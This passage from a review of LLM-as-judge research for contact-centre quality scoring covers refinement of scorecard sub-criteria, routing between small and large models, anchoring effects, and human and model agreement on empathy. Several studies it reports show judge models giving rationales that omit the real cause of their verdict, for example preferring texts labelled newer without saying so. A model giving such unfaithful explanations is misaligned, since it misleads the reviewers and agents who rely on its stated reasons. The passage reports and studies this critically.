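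The published figures are also inconsistent. The twelve scores average 59.4 before refinement and 67.0 after, but Sood and colleagues report 65.1 and 74.1 for the same two Nova models when they compare different pairs of models. Different refinement settings can't explain the gap between 59.4 and 65.1, because both figures come from before refinement. Weighting the questions by number of calls doesn't explain it either, since that raises the average only to 59.5.

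An appendix also gives a different final set of sub-criteria for readiness to help, with a score of 87.9 instead of 62.9. Using 87.9 in the table would raise the average only to 69.1. The paper explains none of this. The gain is similar in both versions, at 7.6 and 9.0 points, so the discrepancy casts more doubt on how good the judge is than on whether it improved.

### When refinement fails

Sood and colleagues say BQR achieves little in two situations. The first is when the original sub-criteria are already explicit. Their examples are the questions on personal data and gathering information, where BQR kept the original wording. The second is when there is little to gain, either because the small model already scores highly, as on acknowledging the issue, or because the large model is no better. For example, Nova Pro scored below Nova Lite on asking the customer to repeat, and BQR made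 Nova Lite worse.

The second rule fits the data well. On the four questions where Nova Pro trailed or led by less than five points, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 to a gain of 2.2. But the researchers drew the rule from these same twelve questions, so it still needs testing on new ones.

The explanation for the personal-data question is less convincing. The question is whether the agent volunteered details such as a date of birth or social security number before the customer gave them, and "yes" marks a failure. With the same sub-criteria, Nova Lite scored 45.5 and Nova Pro 81.5. Neither BQR nor the two methods compared with it closed much of that gap. Volunteering these details may be the most serious failure on the list, since an agent who reads them out to an impostor has helped with a fraud. A company would do better to use the larger model for this question.

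Some of the rewritten sub-criteria also changed the rules. Here are three cases from the before-and-after texts that Sood and colleagues print:

- The scorecard question about names requires the agent to use the customer's name at least three times. The original sub-criteria said three in one place and two in another. The new ones say two throughout, and the score rose by 5.8 points.
- For asking the customer to repeat, the original sub-criteria excluded cases where the agent couldn't hear or understand the answer. The new ones count those cases as evidence for "yes". The score fell by 6.0 points.
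- For staying focused, the original told the judge not to penalise agents for gathering account details or checking that the customer was still there. The new version turns both into requirements. This question had the largest gain of all.

In the third case, the mistaken requirement could match the experts' answers most of the time, because an agent who controls a call well probably also tends to gather account details. But an agent who solved the problem without needing to look anything up would fail the requirement if it were taken literally. BQR keeps whichever wording scores best on the validation calls and doesn't check that the new rules agree with the old ones.

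### Which parts of the method matter

Sood and colleagues also varied the method's settings and averaged the results over all twelve questions. Discarding unusual backward questions made the biggest difference. In the best setup, the average was 74.1 when they discarded a tenth of them and 63.6 when they kept them all. Without this filter, none of their four setups beat the 65.1 they report for the original sub-criteria.

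The researchers argue that without the filter, the sub-criteria fill up with quirks from a few training calls. One unfiltered set, for example, penalised agents for giving a technical detail instead of acknowledging the problem. They also say that discarding too much removes useful ideas. The scores support the second claim less clearly, because in the best setup discarding a quarter gave 69.1 and discarding half gave 71.5.

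Showing the large model the small model's reasoning as well as its answer improved the score in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. This suggests that a rationale can help find misreadings even if it does little to improve the accuracy of the answer. Making the large model's output more random had mixed effects on the score but reduced the average number of rounds BQR needed from 6.35 to 2.5.

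The large model does not have to come from the same developer as the small one. Sood and colleagues tried three small models with up to four large ones each:

| Sub-criteria rewritten by | Nova Lite's score | GPT-5 nano's score | Claude 4.5 Haiku's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original wording) | 65.1 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Nova Pro | 74.1 | 73.0 | not tested |
| Nova Premier | 70.0 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
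| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 76.0 |

Each small model did best with a partner from another developer. The researchers suggest an "echo chamber", in which related models share blind spots and so fail to correct each other. This is plausible, but if the developer made no difference at all, the best partner would still be an outsider for all three small models with a probability of

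$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Most of the differences are also small. The best evidence is Claude 4.5 Haiku's score of 81.0 with Nova Premier, against 75.0 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Haiku had the highest starting score of the three, so its results also show that BQR can be useful for judges that aren't very weak.

### Whose standard the new criteria express

BQR is supposed to capture what experts know but can't put into words. One panel labelled all the conversations in this test, which come from three industries, so the experiment measures how well the small model learned that panel's standard. It doesn't show that BQR can learn what "active listening" means at a particular bank.

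In a side experiment, the researchers replaced the experts' answers with a language model's during refinement, and average macro F1 still rose, from 64.4 to 73.0. They don't specify whose answers they used for the final scores. If they used the experts', BQR hardly needs expert labels for refinement, but if they used the model's, the small model may only have learned to agree with a larger one.

Rewriting sub-criteria automatically may make judge models agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the sub-criteria that five judge models disagreed on most, without using human labels. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for several raters. Agreement with human experts did not detectably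 change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Han and Kim point out that a model can clarify an ambiguous criterion without any evidence of which meaning the human raters intended. They suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean. BQR with expert labels is close to this approach.

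Rewriting sub-criteria without labels can make a judge much worse. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, gave a judge model reports on computer security, some with deliberate errors. With a hand-written checklist, the judge passed 97% of the correct reports. The researchers then repeatedly asked a model to review and improve the checklist. The model added requirements that nobody had asked for, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the judge then passed only 6% of the correct reports.

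BQR has some protection against this, because new sub-criteria must score well on calls that experts have labelled. But it also encourages extra requirements, because its prompt for backward questions asks for ones that the current sub-criteria don't cover. Of the ten sets that BQR changed, nine got longer. The extra length didn't reliably help. For example, the sub-criteria for sounding natural grew to almost five times their original length, with a gain of 2.1 points.

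### Checklists compared with a single question

All of this assumes that a judge does better with a list of sub-criteria than with one overall question. Asgari and colleagues tested this on two public datasets with human labels. In RAGTruth, the judge decides whether an answer is faithful to its source documents, and in SummEdits, whether a summary is consistent with a conversation. The judge either gave one overall verdict or worked through a checklist on which a single "no" meant failure.

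| Number of checks | RAGTruth: good answers passed | RAGTruth: bad answers caught | SummEdits: good summaries passed | SummEdits: bad summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Three checks worked about as well as an overall verdict. With ten, the judge failed more than half of the good answers in RAGTruth and caught only seven percentage points more of the bad ones. This is partly because wrongful failures add up across checks, which also makes three-part rules for active listening too strict. Ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good answers would together pass only about 60% of them. Some checks were also stricter than the human raters, for example by forbidding any conclusion that the sources didn't directly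 state.

The rule for combining the checks mattered a lot. When the judge read the same ten RAGTruth checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the good answers instead of 41%. BQR's prompt instructs the large model to define how the sub-criteria combine, which the 2024 study had left open, but the results are uneven. The sets for readiness to help, understanding the issue and staying focused require every condition to hold, and the general results suggest that this could fail good agents. Three other sets use "and/or", which leaves it unclear whether every condition must hold.

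Checklists may catch some kinds of mistake better than others. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare answers with a correct reference. On a dataset where half the answers were incomplete, judges that split the answer into claims and checked each one were 7 to 15 points less accurate than judges with an overall rubric. They confirmed the claims an answer made without noticing what it left out. Judges that instead split the reference into parts and checked whether the answer covered each one were 12 to 21 points more accurate than those with the overall rubric.

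A scorecard's sub-criteria are closer to the second design because they list what the agent should have done, which is encouraging for questions about skipped steps. But Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting correct ones in half. A coverage check finds that kind of flaw, which is more clear-cut than most problems of tone.

Checklists helped older judge models less consistently. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight judge models with six ways of writing checklists, using a checklist only when a judge's repeated answers were inconsistent. This significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations when the judge picked the better of two texts, but in none when it scored one text at a time, as in QA.

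Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that agreement with human raters also depends on whether a judge makes its checks one at a time. They had GPT-4o judge how well texts followed instructions and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. GPT-4o scored 0.54 when it gave a single overall score and 0.46 when it answered each check in a separate request, but only 0.17 when it answered all the checks in one request, where it heavily favoured "yes". Judges in BQR also handle all the sub-criteria in one request, though they finish with an overall answer instead of a count of passes. Separate requests might make them more accurate, but each call would need several times as many requests, which would reduce the savings from using a small model.

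## Sending suspected failures to a larger model, and the effect of faulty rationales

When failures are rare, even an accurate judge can be wrong about half of the agents it flags. Suppose a judge model checks 1,000 calls for whether the agent verified the caller's identity, and 50 agents didn't. The judge catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags only 5% of the 950 good calls. That makes 45 correct flags and about 47.5 false ones, so its precision is

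$$\frac{45}{45 + 47.5} \approx 49\%$$

If only 10 of the 1,000 agents had failed, precision would be about 15%. In the original example, catching every failure would raise precision only to 51%, while wrongly flagging 1% of the good calls instead of 5% would raise it to 83%.

An agent who is wrongly flagged may be coached on a step she did carry out, or lose a bonus. Sood and colleagues, who developed the STREAQ system at Observe.AI in 2025, also mention unnecessary compliance reviews, wasted reviewer time and agents' loss of trust. In their test, the company's small fine-tuned model had a precision of only 54.2% on answers of interest. They designed STREAQ to raise that figure without paying for a large model on every answer.

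### How STREAQ divides the work

The system handles each scorecard question in three steps:

1. The small model, a fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, writes its evidence, synthesis and answer.
2. A router reads the question, the sub-criteria, the transcript and the small model's full response, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. The router is a text classifier that the researchers trained on earlier answers, which they had compared with experts' answers.
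3. If the router predicts that the answer is right, it stands. Otherwise a large model answers the question again, and its answer is final.

The router therefore screens for the small model's mistakes, not for agents' failures. It can send the large model a call that the small model cleared, and the large model may then find a failure that the small one missed. The published costs suggest that the router sends on about 40% of answers. Referral could also be based on a probability stated by the small model, but this router doesn't rely on one.

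The researchers also tried a simpler rule, which sends an answer to the large model only when the small model gives the rarer answer, so the large model can cancel flags but never add any. With Amazon's Nova-Pro as the large model, precision rose to 81.2%, but recall fell to 50.3%, from 64.1% for the small model alone. Sending answers at random gave 60.6% precision and 68.2% recall. The trained router did better than random selection on both measures, with 76.2% precision and 71.9% recall, at a slightly higher cost.

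### What the company saves and loses

Sood and colleagues tested six large models on 1,879 question-conversation pairs, covering ten scorecard questions. They ran each model in three ways: on all the pairs, on only those the router passed on, and on those same passed-on pairs with the small model's rationale and answer in the prompt. They also estimated the cost of scoring 1.5 million conversations a day on about 15 questions each, at July 2025 prices. Each pair of percentages below gives precision and recall on the rarer answer.

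| Large model | Answers everything | Daily cost | Routed, with small model's rationale | Daily cost | Routed, without it | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-Pro | 79.0 / 77.3 | $34,162 | 70.2 / 61.2 | $17,842 | 76.2 / 71.9 | $13,727 |
| Nova-Premier | 82.3 / 78.0 | $114,122 | 74.3 / 71.3 | $60,950 | 77.8 / 70.7 | $45,470 |
| o3-mini | 80.5 / 76.8 | $90,097 | 73.6 / 70.6 | $40,354 | 76.8 / 71.4 | $39,246 |
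| GPT-4o | 79.9 / 84.2 | $135,779 | 73.5 / 72.6 | $67,775 | 76.7 / 77.0 | $55,156 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.4 / 83.0 | $43,059 | 65.9 / 61.2 | $20,476 | 71.5 / 73.0 | $17,019 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.6 / 83.5 | $204,956 | 76.0 / 74.2 | $87,533 | 78.1 / 74.9 | $79,649 |

The paper's main claim is that routing with Nova-Pro cuts the daily cost by 48%, from $34,162 to $17,842, and retains 88.9% of the precision. The claim leaves out recall, which fell from 77.3% to 61.2%, lower than the small model's recall on its own. Out of every 100 rare answers, this system misses about 16 more than Nova-Pro would.

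These figures also come from the weaker version, in which Nova-Pro sees the small model's rationale. Sood and colleagues recommend the version without the rationale, which retains 96% of the precision and 93% of the recall. They give its cost as $13,727 in one table and $17,842 in another, but the lower figure is more plausible because omitting the rationale shortens the prompts.

The real savings are probably smaller than either figure, because the routed costs seem to leave out the cost of the small model. The small model answers every question first, at $3,070 a day, but the reported cost of routing to the cheap Nova Lite is only $1,065. Adding the $3,070 would reduce the saving from 48% to 39%. The recommended version would still save about 51%.

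Routing to the best model available doesn't always make sense either. Nova-Pro alone had higher precision and recall than either version that routed to Claude 4 Sonnet, at less than half the cost.

The test is also easier than real scoring because the researchers chose conversations so that both answers were reasonably common, with the rarer answer making up 36% of the pairs. If the average error rates carried over to a question that only 5% of agents fail, precision would be roughly 26% for Nova-Pro, 23% for the recommended version of STREAQ and 10% for the small model. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that most flags would be false.

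On six of the ten questions, including whether the agent verified the customer's identity, "yes" is both the good answer and the rarer one in the test set. The researchers say they measured precision and recall on the rarer answer, so for those six questions the scores would show how well a judge recognises good conduct rather than how well it catches failures.

It is also unclear why 38% of the pairs were removed. The paper reports keeping those on which at least three of five experts agreed, but when five people answer yes or no, at least three always agree. The researchers may have used a stricter threshold or allowed a third answer.

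Sood and colleagues consider some loss of precision reasonable if people check the flags, but that checking could easily cost more than the recommended version saves. The saving is about $17,400 a day over 22.5 million answers, or less than a tenth of a cent per answer. If dismissing a false flag takes a dollar of a reviewer's time, one extra false flag per 1,300 answers would cancel the saving. The crude estimates above imply about one extra false flag per hundred answers. Few companies would check every flag at this scale, but those that check many of them should probably pay for the better judge.

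### How a faulty rationale misleads the larger model

One would expect a capable model to benefit from seeing a weaker model's work, or at least to do no worse. Sood and colleagues tested this with Nova-Pro by adding and removing parts of the prompt:

| Setup | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 54.2% | 64.1% | 67.0% |
| Routed, with small model's rationale | 69.3% | 60.4% | 73.1% |
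| The same, plus an instruction to write a separate analysis first | 70.2% | 61.2% | 74.5% |
| Routed, without small model's rationale | 76.2% | 71.9% | 79.3% |
| Nova-Pro answers everything | 79.0% | 77.3% | 82.0% |

Withholding the small model's rationale added 6 points of precision and almost 11 points of recall. The prompts that included the rationale told Nova-Pro to examine it critically and override it if necessary, but this evidently wasn't enough. Asking for a separate analysis first added only about a point. The rationale was already in the prompt, so it could influence everything Nova-Pro wrote, including the separate analysis.

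The researchers give an example in which the customer stops responding, and the small model has to judge whether the agent followed the protocol for this. The correct answer is "no" because the agent never said that the conversation was ending for lack of a response. The small model answered "yes". It wrote that the agent hadn't used the phrases in the sub-criteria, but that a remark about waiting for a refund to go through was an indirect way of ending the conversation.

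The large model answered "no" on its own. When the prompt included the small model's rationale, it repeated the refund argument almost word for word and answered "yes". It also argued that the customer's last message was unclear and might have led the agent to end the conversation.

The router makes this problem worse because it passes on answers that are probably wrong, so their rationales are mostly faulty too. The experiment doesn't show that a sound rationale would do harm. It also can't separate the effect of the rationale from that of the small model's yes or no, because the prompt contained both.

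An earlier verdict can bias a model's judgment even without a rationale. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note saying that the text was a revision and had earlier received a low score. The earlier scores were random, but seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was included. The average drop was 0.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. In a classification task with data from the communications company Infobip, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and reversed about 10% of correct judgments. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the effect on scores in the one setting where the researchers tried them.

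A judge can also become too lenient when it is shown the long reasoning behind an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judges given only a model's answer with judges also given its reasoning. In one test, without the reasoning, the small judge Qwen3-8B passed 63.8% of answers. With it, the judge passed 93.6%, and its agreement with the correct verdicts fell from 54.6% to 41.2%.

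### Reasoning before the verdict

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites several studies in which models' scores were closer to people's when the models wrote their own rationales. But this may help less when the criteria are already clear, as they are in a scorecard question with good sub-criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found diminishing returns from step-by-step reasoning once GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B had detailed criteria. In the 2024 Observe.AI test, listing evidence made practically no difference to the fine-tuned model.

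Reasoning seems to make weaker judges more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. On the harder comparisons, weaker models lost the most consistency, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed instructions made scores more stable across different wordings of the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning helped further. These results aren't evidence of better agreement with reviewers, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

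Newer models often reason internally before answering. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions. Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

That is encouraging for anyone paying for 22.5 million answers a day, but these judges were given the correct answers. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 items. On the 47 most disputed items, changing the effort reversed 13.5% of verdicts, although this wasn't statistically significant. Questions about empathy or active listening are probably more like those 47. The experiment also compared only lower and higher levels of reasoning, so it didn't test judges that use none.

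Prompt length had a clearer effect. Wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with long, detailed instructions, while overall accuracy barely changed. If the same happens in QA, a manager who adds instructions to catch more failures may also get more false flags.

### Three checks on a rationale

A score closer to the reviewers' doesn't mean the rationale is sound. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out that none of the studies it cites on the benefits of rationales tested whether the rationales gave the real reasons for the score (faithfulness). Faithfulness is only one of three things worth checking.

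The easiest check is to have a program search the transcript for the quoted passage. This would catch an invented quotation, but it works only if the judge quotes exactly. The small model in the refund example paraphrased the agent's remark, so a search for its wording might find nothing even though the remark was real.

Checking whether the passage supports the sub-criterion takes more judgement. The refund remark fails this check because waiting for a refund isn't the same as telling a silent customer that the conversation is over. A reviewer can see this by reading the passage beside the sub-criterion. A second judge model could also do this check, but given the evidence on anchoring, it shouldn't see the first judge's answer. Neither check finds evidence that the judge left out, such as the hearing-aid customer's request for something to read.

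The hardest thing to establish is whether the cited passage caused the judge's answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes rationales that persuade people but cite features that played no part in the decision. Careful reading won't expose such a rationale, because everything it cites may be true and relevant. Testing it requires changing the input and running the judge again. If the answer stays the same without the cited passage, the passage may not have mattered, although the judge could have had enough other evidence. If the answer changes when a detail that should be irrelevant is altered, the rationale has probably left out part of the cause.

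The STREAQ experiment is a test of this kind. In the refund example, removing the small model's rationale and answer changed the large model's answer from "yes" to "no". Yet the large model's rationale presented the refund argument as its own reading of the conversation and didn't mention the small model.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which six judge models chose the better of two texts. The researchers labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On explanations of factual topics, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the "new" text, but its stated reasons never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's choices shifted by 32 points even though it mentioned the dates 57% of the time.

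This may not fully apply to QA, because the prompt asked for the choice before the reason. A judge that lists evidence first might give more faithful reasons. But it might also have reached its conclusion before starting the list, and the order of the text alone can't rule that out.

The refund example gives another reason for caution. The large model answered "no" twice from the same prompt, without seeing the small model's rationale. One of its rationales described a customer who had stopped responding, and the other described a vocal and frustrated customer. Both may be accurate for different parts of the conversation, but an agent who received only one could easily mistake it for the definitive reason for her score.

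### Whether rationales mislead human checkers

Companies often rely on a person to catch the judge's mistakes, and the rationale is supposed to help that person. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect people on a similarly subjective task. They asked 124 people to classify news articles as left, centre or right, first alone and then with GPT-4's label and an explanation. People who saw a one-sentence explanation changed 7.5% of their answers, while those who saw a three-point explanation changed 19.9%.

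Participants' confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not GPT-4's label matched the reference label, which was the publisher's political leaning. Their agreement with the reference rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4's label matched it and fell from 26% to 18% when it didn't. The experiment had no group that saw only a label, so the labels themselves may have caused some of these changes. The two kinds of explanation also came with different labels for 8 of the 60 articles.

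Explanations can help people find errors when the reasoning is easy to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People recovered from 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw only its answer, and from 47.5%, still less than half, when they also saw its explanation. With explanations, they also agreed more often with its correct answers. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, and so does a transcript if the question is whether the agent stated a payment date. A fluent paragraph about why an agent sounded unsympathetic is much harder to refute.

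How well people check a model's output depends on the checker as well as the question. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of its suggestions, including more that were already right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. None of these experiments used QA reviewers, who know the work better than most participants but may have a long queue of calls to review.

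Human checking can also make a judge look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Those who saw a model's suggestions on subjective questions moved towards its answers and felt more confident, but didn't work faster. The model's F1 score on some labels was as much as 0.56 higher when it was graded against their answers than against those of people who had worked alone. A contact centre that measures its judge by how often reviewers change the score has the same problem. To learn how accurate the judge is, the centre needs reviewers to score at least a sample of calls before they see the judge's answer or rationale.

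## Experts, crowd workers and models rating empathy

Reviewers who score calls without seeing the judge model's answers may still disagree with each other, especially on soft skills such as listening. When they do, no judge model can match them all.

### Agreement among QA reviewers

There are few published figures for working QA reviewers. The most detailed are in *Summarizing Behaviour* (Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, 2016), for which eight QA supervisors at one of Europe's largest call-centre companies scored real calls. Three scored 288 calls to the Paris public transport authority, and the other five scored 300 calls to an Italian computer help desk. They marked each question pass, fail or N/A. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, for seven of the questions.

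| Question | French calls: pass / fail / N/A | Kappa, French | Kappa, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the opening procedure | 286 / 2 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Gives reasons when asking the customer to wait | 175 / 3 / 110 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Is polite and proactive | 283 / 2 / 3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Follows the closing script | 274 / 3 / 11 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Ability to listen | 270 / 12 / 6 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
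| Listens actively and asks relevant questions | 268 / 11 / 9 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Uses positive words | 154 / 67 / 67 | −0.13 | 0.15 |

The supervisors agreed on active listening hardly more than by chance. Rare failures tend to lower kappa, and most of these calls passed, but this can't fully explain the low agreement. The opening procedure had even fewer failures, and all three French supervisors identified the same two calls as failures. "Uses positive words" had plenty of failures and the worst agreement of all. Danieli and colleagues suggest that agents seldom use strikingly positive or negative words, so the supervisors had little evidence to judge by.

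Some of the good Italian figures are less impressive than they look. For example, the kappa for the opening procedure was 0.66, but by majority vote the procedure didn't apply in 287 of the 300 calls, and no agent failed it in the other 13. The kappa therefore mostly reflects agreement about whether the question applied.

Danieli and colleagues recommend splitting questions that cover several things, such as listening and asking relevant questions. This seems sensible, but it probably helps only if the parts are easier to observe than the whole, because "ability to listen" covers only one thing and still did badly.

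The supervisors could also agree that a call was problematic but fail the agent on different questions. The agent might then get a similar total score from either supervisor but quite different coaching.

### The same reviewer, twice

Reviewers can disagree because they apply different standards or because each scores inconsistently. Researchers separate the two causes by having the same person score the same call again later.

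Danieli and colleagues had two supervisors each re-score 60 calls without seeing their earlier answers. Consistency, measured by an intraclass correlation on which 1 is perfect, was 0.93 when less than 41 days had passed and 0.80 after 41 to 90 days. The 0.80 may be a misprint, because the formula in the paper gives 0.94. Either way, these supervisors seem to have had fairly stable standards that differed from their colleagues'.

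A study of Dutch medical telephone lines, whose staff decide how urgently callers need care, gives contrary evidence. In *Development and testing of the KERNset*, Smits, Keizer and colleagues (2017) had eight experienced raters score 114 calls on 24 items, each from 0 to 4. Two raters gave the same score 45% of the time. Raters who scored the same call again four weeks later matched their own first score only 55% of the time. Allowing a difference of one point raised these figures to 73% and 84%. Much of the disagreement between raters therefore arose because individual raters scored inconsistently.

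Raters scored whether the nurse paid attention to the caller's experience, an item close to a scorecard question on empathy. Two raters gave the same score 24.6% of the time. About 20% would have matched by chance, given how often raters used each score on this item.

A calibration session can bring two reviewers' standards closer together, but it won't do much for a reviewer who rates the same call differently from day to day. Reducing that inconsistency takes a clearer question or several ratings per call. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took a majority vote of three annotators after three rounds of training, which few centres could afford for routine scoring. Even *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a research project with 1,294 calls, had only one assessor per call, and its assessors showed a "similar-to-me" bias.

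### Experts, crowds and Gemini on 21 kinds of empathy

The fullest comparison of people and models on empathy does not use contact-centre calls. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, took 200 text conversations in which one side shares a personal problem and the other offers support. There were 50 from each of four datasets, and each dataset came with its own questions:

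- Empathetic Dialogues has short chats between crowd workers, with three questions on a five-point scale.
- EPITOME has replies to mental-health posts on Reddit, with three questions on a three-point scale.
- Perceived Empathy has written replies to strangers' accounts of a difficult situation, with nine questions on a seven-point scale.
- Lend an Ear has live four-minute chats about trouble at work, in which a person comforts a partner who isn't human. It has six questions on a five-point scale.

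Even the longest of these, the Lend an Ear chats, had a median length of 385 words. None of the supporters had to look up an account or follow a refund policy.

Three of the paper's authors, all communication specialists, served as the experts, and each answered every question. Between one and eleven crowd workers had rated each conversation. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their prompt included an explanation of empathic communication, three scored examples and an instruction to give a number without a rationale.

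Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference. They compared the crowd's and Gemini's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings.

| What the raters judged | Two experts | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
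| Exploring experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Empathy, as a single rating | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Relevance of the replies | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Median of all 21 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

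The experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less on whether the supporter had shown understanding, and according to the paper, judging intentions from a transcript involves guesswork. Gemini also tended to agree more with the experts where they agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67).

Dismissing emotions is a worrying exception, because an agent who brushes off upset customers is probably the one a contact centre most needs to find. The experts reached 0.49, so the behaviour can be recognised to some extent, but Gemini reached only 0.17. In a separate comparison of all three models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, none scored above 0.14. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble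 as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but the others took it as validation, encouragement or understanding.

Gemini also did badly on the single rating for empathy, the closest to a scorecard question like "Was the agent empathetic?" It did better on most of the narrower questions, but those were mostly asked about different conversations, so this doesn't clearly show whether sub-criteria help.

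The medians of 0.58 and 0.60 suggest that Gemini is as good as an expert, but the comparison favours it slightly. The first figure compares one expert with another, while the second compares Gemini with the median of three, which is less erratic. Suppose that each expert's rating is a shared view plus random error. If one expert's ratings have a variance of 1, the average of three has a variance of 0.58 + 0.42/3 = 0.72. A fourth expert as good as the others would then agree with that average at a weighted kappa of

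$$\frac{2 \times 0.58}{1 + 0.72} \approx 0.67$$

The median figure would be slightly lower, but Gemini is still a little below it. The phrase "almost as well as human experts", from Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), is about right for Gemini but overstates the performance of GPT-4o, whose median in the separate comparison was 0.40. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's median to 0.47 and Claude's from 0.52 to 0.57, but lowered Gemini's from 0.53 to 0.48.

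These models are now old, and the experts had little training on the questions. With more practice, the experts would probably have agreed more closely with each other, which would have set a higher standard for comparison.

### What the crowd workers saw differently

The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect the crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well. The models' ratings usually fell between those of the two groups, so a contact centre that replaced strict reviewers with a model might see its empathy scores rise even if its agents did nothing differently.

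Trained crowd workers who agree with each other can still disagree with experts. The EPITOME workers had up to an hour of training, and *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) reports an average kappa of 0.69 among them. On the sample that Kumar and colleagues used, however, the workers' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.70 on expressing warmth to 0.37 on communicating understanding. A QA team could likewise align its scoring in calibration sessions and still apply a standard that outsiders wouldn't recognise.

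The experts' standard may not be the right one either. In the Perceived Empathy data, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On the six questions they answered, their ratings agreed better with the crowd's (a median of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). The crowd and the recipients both rated generously, which may explain their agreement better than shared insight does. But a company that wants customers to feel heard should at least check whether its scorecard results are related to whether customers feel that way.

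Converting a graded judgement to yes or no also makes agreement depend on the cut-off. When raters judged how accepted a reply would make someone feel, the F1 score between one expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on which point of the seven-point scale was the lowest counted as "yes". A yes-or-no scorecard question on empathy has a cut-off too, though it is usually unwritten.

### Complaint handling, and judges that are too kind

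Complaints are closer to contact-centre work. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built a benchmark of 2,500 scenarios from real complaints that customers sent to companies on X. The scenarios cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. In the simulated conversations, one model plays the customer and reveals the details gradually, while another plays the service agent.

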